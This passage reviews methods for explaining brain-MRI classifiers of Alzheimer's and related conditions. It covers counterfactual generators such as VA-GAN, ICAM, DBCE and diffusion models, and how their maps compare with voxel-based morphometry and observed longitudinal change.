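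The map also describes the convolutional network with a temporary output layer, not the SVM that produced the final predictions. Chen fixed the random seed, so it is unknown whether the rim would appear with a different one. Even if it did, it could still come from a preprocessing error in the scans, which would be present in every training run.

Chen describes the highlighted midline frontal, temporal and parietal areas as broadly consistent with earlier autism research. Those areas cover so much of the brain that some agreement was likely whatever the network had learned. A VBM map of the same scans would be a more specific comparison, but it might show little if the differences are small. It could also contain the same rim if it used the same skull-stripped images. Repeating both analyses with different skull-stripping software, and adjusting VBM for image quality, would better indicate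 whether the rim is related to autism.

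## Maps made by generating an altered scan

A network may recognise Alzheimer's disease from the hippocampus alone, so even a faithful attribution map can leave out other damaged regions. Some researchers therefore train a generator, a network that redraws a patient's scan as it might look without the disease. The redrawn scan is called a "counterfactual", and subtracting the original from it gives a map of everything the generator changed.

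### VA-GAN

Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, trained a generator on ADNI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and people with mild cognitive impairment. They chose mild impairment as the comparison because many ADNI participants were scanned both before and after progressing from it to Alzheimer's disease. This let the researchers check the maps against the actual changes between those scans.

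Their method, VA-GAN, takes a patient's scan $x$ and produces a map $M(x)$ of the same size. Adding the two gives the altered scan, $x + M(x)$. A second network, the critic $D$, gives each scan a score. Training adjusts the critic to score real scans from the comparison group higher than altered ones, and adjusts the generator to close that gap. A limit on how steeply the critic's score can change makes the gap approximate the earth mover's distance between the two sets of scans. The full objective is

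$$\min_M \max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D(x_{\text{MCI}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[D\bigl(x_{\text{AD}}+M(x_{\text{AD}})\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x_{\text{AD}})\rVert_1$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over scans and the subscripts mark mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The last term penalises the total size of the change. Without it, the generator could satisfy the critic by replacing the patient's brain with a different person's. VA-GAN contains no classifier, so the user has to know already which group a scan belongs to.

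Baumgartner and colleagues first tested the idea on 10,000 artificial images. Every "patient" image had a square in the centre and another in either the upper left or the lower right. The central square was enough to identify a patient, and maps from guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients showed little else. The normalised cross-correlation (NCC) with the true squares was 0.14 for guided backpropagation, 0.36 for Integrated Gradients and 0.94 for VA-GAN.

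The critic, which keeps the altered scan realistic, was essential. When the researchers instead searched without a critic for a small, smooth change that lowered a classifier's score, the NCC was 0.06.

### What the average map has to show

If the generator did its job perfectly, the altered patient scans would have the same distribution as the comparison scans, and therefore the same average at every voxel. Over $n$ patients,

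$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_v(x^{(i)}) = \bar x_v^{\,\text{comparison}} - \bar x_v^{\,\text{patients}}$$

A perfect generator's average map would equal the raw group difference, which anyone can compute without a neural network. It would therefore necessarily agree with a voxel-wise difference map of the same scans. This agreement would show that the generator had trained well, but not which features a classifier uses.

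The raw difference also includes any other differences between the groups. About half of the scans that Baumgartner and colleagues used came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the rest from 3-tesla scanners, and the two types produce images of different quality. If one group had more 3-tesla scans, the generator would learn to change the image quality as well as the anatomy. A VBM analysis can include scanner strength as a covariate, but the VA-GAN objective has no equivalent adjustment.

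A generator also produces a separate map for each patient, but the group data don't fully determine those maps. Suppose half the patients have a hippocampal volume of 2 ml and half have 3 ml, while half the comparison group have 3 ml and half have 4 ml. One generator could add 1 ml to every patient's hippocampus. Another could add 2 ml to the smaller hippocampi and nothing to the larger ones. Both reproduce the comparison group exactly with an average change of 1 ml, so the critic and the penalty score them equally. Only scans of the same people at different stages could show which individual maps are right.

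### Separating the phenotype from other anatomy

Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *ICAM*, tried to make the individual maps more reliable by splitting each scan into two codes. The "content" code should describe anatomy unrelated to the phenotype, such as overall brain shape, and the "attribute" code should contain everything related to it. To keep group information out of the content code, they trained one network to predict the person's group from that code and trained the content encoder to make the prediction fail. A classification layer trains the attribute code to carry information about the group.

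The method alters a scan by keeping its content code and replacing its attribute code. It draws random attribute codes until the classification layer assigns one to the other group, then generates a scan from that code and the original content code. Repeating this gives many possible altered scans for one person, which are used to compute an average map of the changes and a map of how much they vary. VA-GAN produces only one map per scan.

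*ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer that predicts a continuous phenotype, such as age or a cognitive test score. In UK Biobank, its age predictions were off by 2.2 years on average. The researchers trained an independent classifier to tell younger adults from older ones, then gave it scans of older people that ICAM or VA-GAN had altered to look young. It classified 82% of ICAM's altered scans as young, compared with 12% of VA-GAN's.

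VA-GAN had therefore usually failed to complete the change. Bass and colleagues think it mainly adjusts brightness, whereas ICAM can change the shape of structures. The size penalty may also contribute, since it is lower when the generator makes only part of the change. NCC can't detect this problem, because a change in the right places but at a tenth of the right magnitude gets the same score as a complete one.

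Separating the codes doesn't remove confounding. In the ADNI experiment, the people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 75 years old and those with mild impairment averaged 72. Age helps distinguish the groups, so signs of ageing can enter the attribute code and appear on the map as effects of the disease.

### Altering a scan until a given classifier changes its answer

VA-GAN and ICAM show how groups differ, but mapping what an existing classifier responds to requires using that classifier to make the map. *DBCE* (Peters, Lebrat and colleagues) does this without training a generator. The method places a grid of control points over the scan and moves them so that the image stretches and shrinks smoothly between them. It reruns the classifier after each small step and stops when the prediction changes from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. This took about 33 steps, or 8 seconds, per scan.

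Three penalties restrict the deformation. One prevents the tissue from folding over itself, one keeps the movement small, and one confines it to the brain or a chosen region. These penalties exclude the speckled, invisible changes that can fool a classifier, but a smooth deformation may still be one that no disease would cause. A deformation also can't create new tissue types, so the method would suit shrinkage much better than white-matter lesions.

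Averaged over 235 people, the changes were mostly in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles. Peters and colleagues also confined the deformation to one anatomical region at a time and found that few regions could flip the prediction on their own. They conclude that the network combined evidence from several regions. That seems likely, although the penalties also limit how far a single structure can move.

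Maps from four training runs of the same network had a structural similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical. This is encouraging, but smooth maps that are zero in most places tend to look alike anyway.

DBCE stops altering the scan as soon as the prediction flips, so its maps again show only enough evidence to change the prediction and can leave out damaged regions.

*Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021) combines the two approaches. Its generator must produce a realistic scan that a given classifier assigns to the target group. The resulting map depends on the classifier, but some of the changes may only make the scan look real, and the map doesn't show which ones.

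### Observed change as the reference

Researchers make a reference map from real change using two scans of the same person, one from before the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and one from after. They align the scans without altering their shape and subtract one from the other. The map is specific to one person and doesn't require different brains to match a template, so it avoids two weaknesses of VBM as a reference.

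Three studies compared such maps with generated maps and with post-hoc attribution maps, which are computed from a trained classifier. The table gives the average NCC for turning an Alzheimer's scan into one with mild impairment.

| Map | Baumgartner and colleagues, 50 people | *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, 12 people | *ICAM-reg*, 61 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAM | – | – | 0.683 |
| ICAM-reg | – | – | 0.655 |
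| Learn-Explain-Reinforce | – | 0.299 | – |
| VA-GAN | 0.27 | 0.285 | 0.653 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.212 | 0.541 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.378 |
| Class activation map or Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.215 | 0.321 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 0.360 |

The generative methods scored highest in all three studies, which is good evidence that they capture more of the visible progression than post-hoc maps do. The differences among the generative methods are small. ICAM scored 0.03 higher than VA-GAN, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 across people.

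The scores aren't comparable between studies. VA-GAN scored 0.27 in one study and 0.653 in another, and guided backpropagation ranked worst of all methods in one but best of the post-hoc methods in the other. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this. Bass and colleagues masked the maps to brain tissue and used absolute values, so thickening the cortex where it should have been thinned would not lower a map's score. VA-GAN made this kind of error in an example from *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, where it thinned parts of the cortex that it should have thickened.

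Absolute values can also raise the score expected by chance. NCC usually subtracts each map's average first, which makes it an ordinary correlation. In versions that skip this step, the absolute values of two unrelated maps of normally distributed noise would score about 0.64. Scores from random maps or an edge filter would make the last column much easier to interpret. An edge filter might do well, because slight misalignment between the two scans leaves bright lines along the brain's edges. The same lines may have raised guided backpropagation's score, since it tends to trace edges.

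Noise in the reference also limits how high any map can score. If only a tenth of the variance in an observed change map were real change, a perfect prediction of that change would correlate with the map at 0.32. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that this noise, along with normal aging between scans, makes it hard to draw conclusions from their scores. They excluded anyone whose two scans came from scanners of different field strengths, because the difference in image quality could have obscured the effects of the disease.

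Baumgartner and colleagues found that the gradient-based maps tended to show only the hippocampus. They suspect that the classifier had learned to rely on the hippocampus and ignore other regions. If so, the post-hoc maps may have scored low because of the classifier rather than the attribution methods.

### Compared with a voxel-wise test

Heo and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitatively Interpretable Model for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction using Deep Counterfactuals*, made the most direct comparison with a statistical map. They used the generator from *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* to alter scans from ADNI and a Korean study, then turned the real and altered scans into grey-matter maps with much the same steps as VBM. They averaged the absolute difference between each person's two maps to get an "effect map", and compared it with a voxel-wise t-test between the real scans of the two groups.

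Some areas stood out on both maps and others on only one, but Oh and colleagues give no overlap score. They describe the effect map as more finely localised, but the thresholds could account for this. They kept the top 1% of the effect map, which fixes its size, but kept every voxel with p < 0.01 on the statistical map. With 433 healthy people and 359 patients in ADNI, even modest shrinkage would meet that threshold, so the statistical map could cover far more of the brain. Keeping the top 1% of both maps would be a fairer comparison.

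They also argue that the effect map is better localised because regions chosen from it led to more accurate classification, but the regions most useful for classification aren't necessarily the most damaged.

### Diffusion models

Newer generators are often diffusion models, which are trained to turn random noise into a realistic scan in many small steps. To alter an existing scan, the software runs this process partway backwards, changes a detail such as the person's age, and runs it forwards again.

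Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, tested this against real follow-up scans. They took each person's first scan, generated versions of it at the ages of the later visits, and measured the ventricles. The correlation between generated and real volumes, calculated within each person, averaged 0.59, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for two other models. However, 41 of the 71 people had only two scans, and a correlation between two points can only be +1 or −1. For those people, it shows whether the model predicted the right direction of change but not whether it predicted the right amount. The model's errors in volume, which are more informative, were also significantly smaller than those of the other two models.

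The same researchers then tried to reproduce the subtler effects of alcohol use disorder. In real scans of 222 people with the disorder and 199 controls, cortical volume differed in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, the insula and the cingulate cortex, but not in the occipital lobe. Their full method predicts how a person's regional volumes would change with a different diagnosis. It then redraws the outline of each region to match, and the diffusion model generates a scan that follows the outlines. The altered scans showed the same five differences and no occipital one. Without the outlines, the model reproduced none of the five when the researchers compared real controls with scans altered to show the disorder.

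This result shows that the generator can draw small changes accurately, but it is weak evidence that it identified them independently. The module that predicts the volumes learned their link with diagnosis from other participants in the same study, and it covers only the five regions that differ. The agreement with the regional statistics was therefore largely built into the method. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020), which introduced the framework behind this module, cautions that any conclusion depends on the assumed causes being correct.

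Changing one region can also disturb others. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) tested several generators on ADNI scans and found that guiding them with anatomical measurements successfully changed the intended regions but did not preserve the rest of the brain well. On a difference map, those unintended changes would look like effects of the phenotype. Comparing the map with observed change or VBM voxel by voxel could help expose them, but Li and colleagues' volume measurements would miss any change outside the measured regions.
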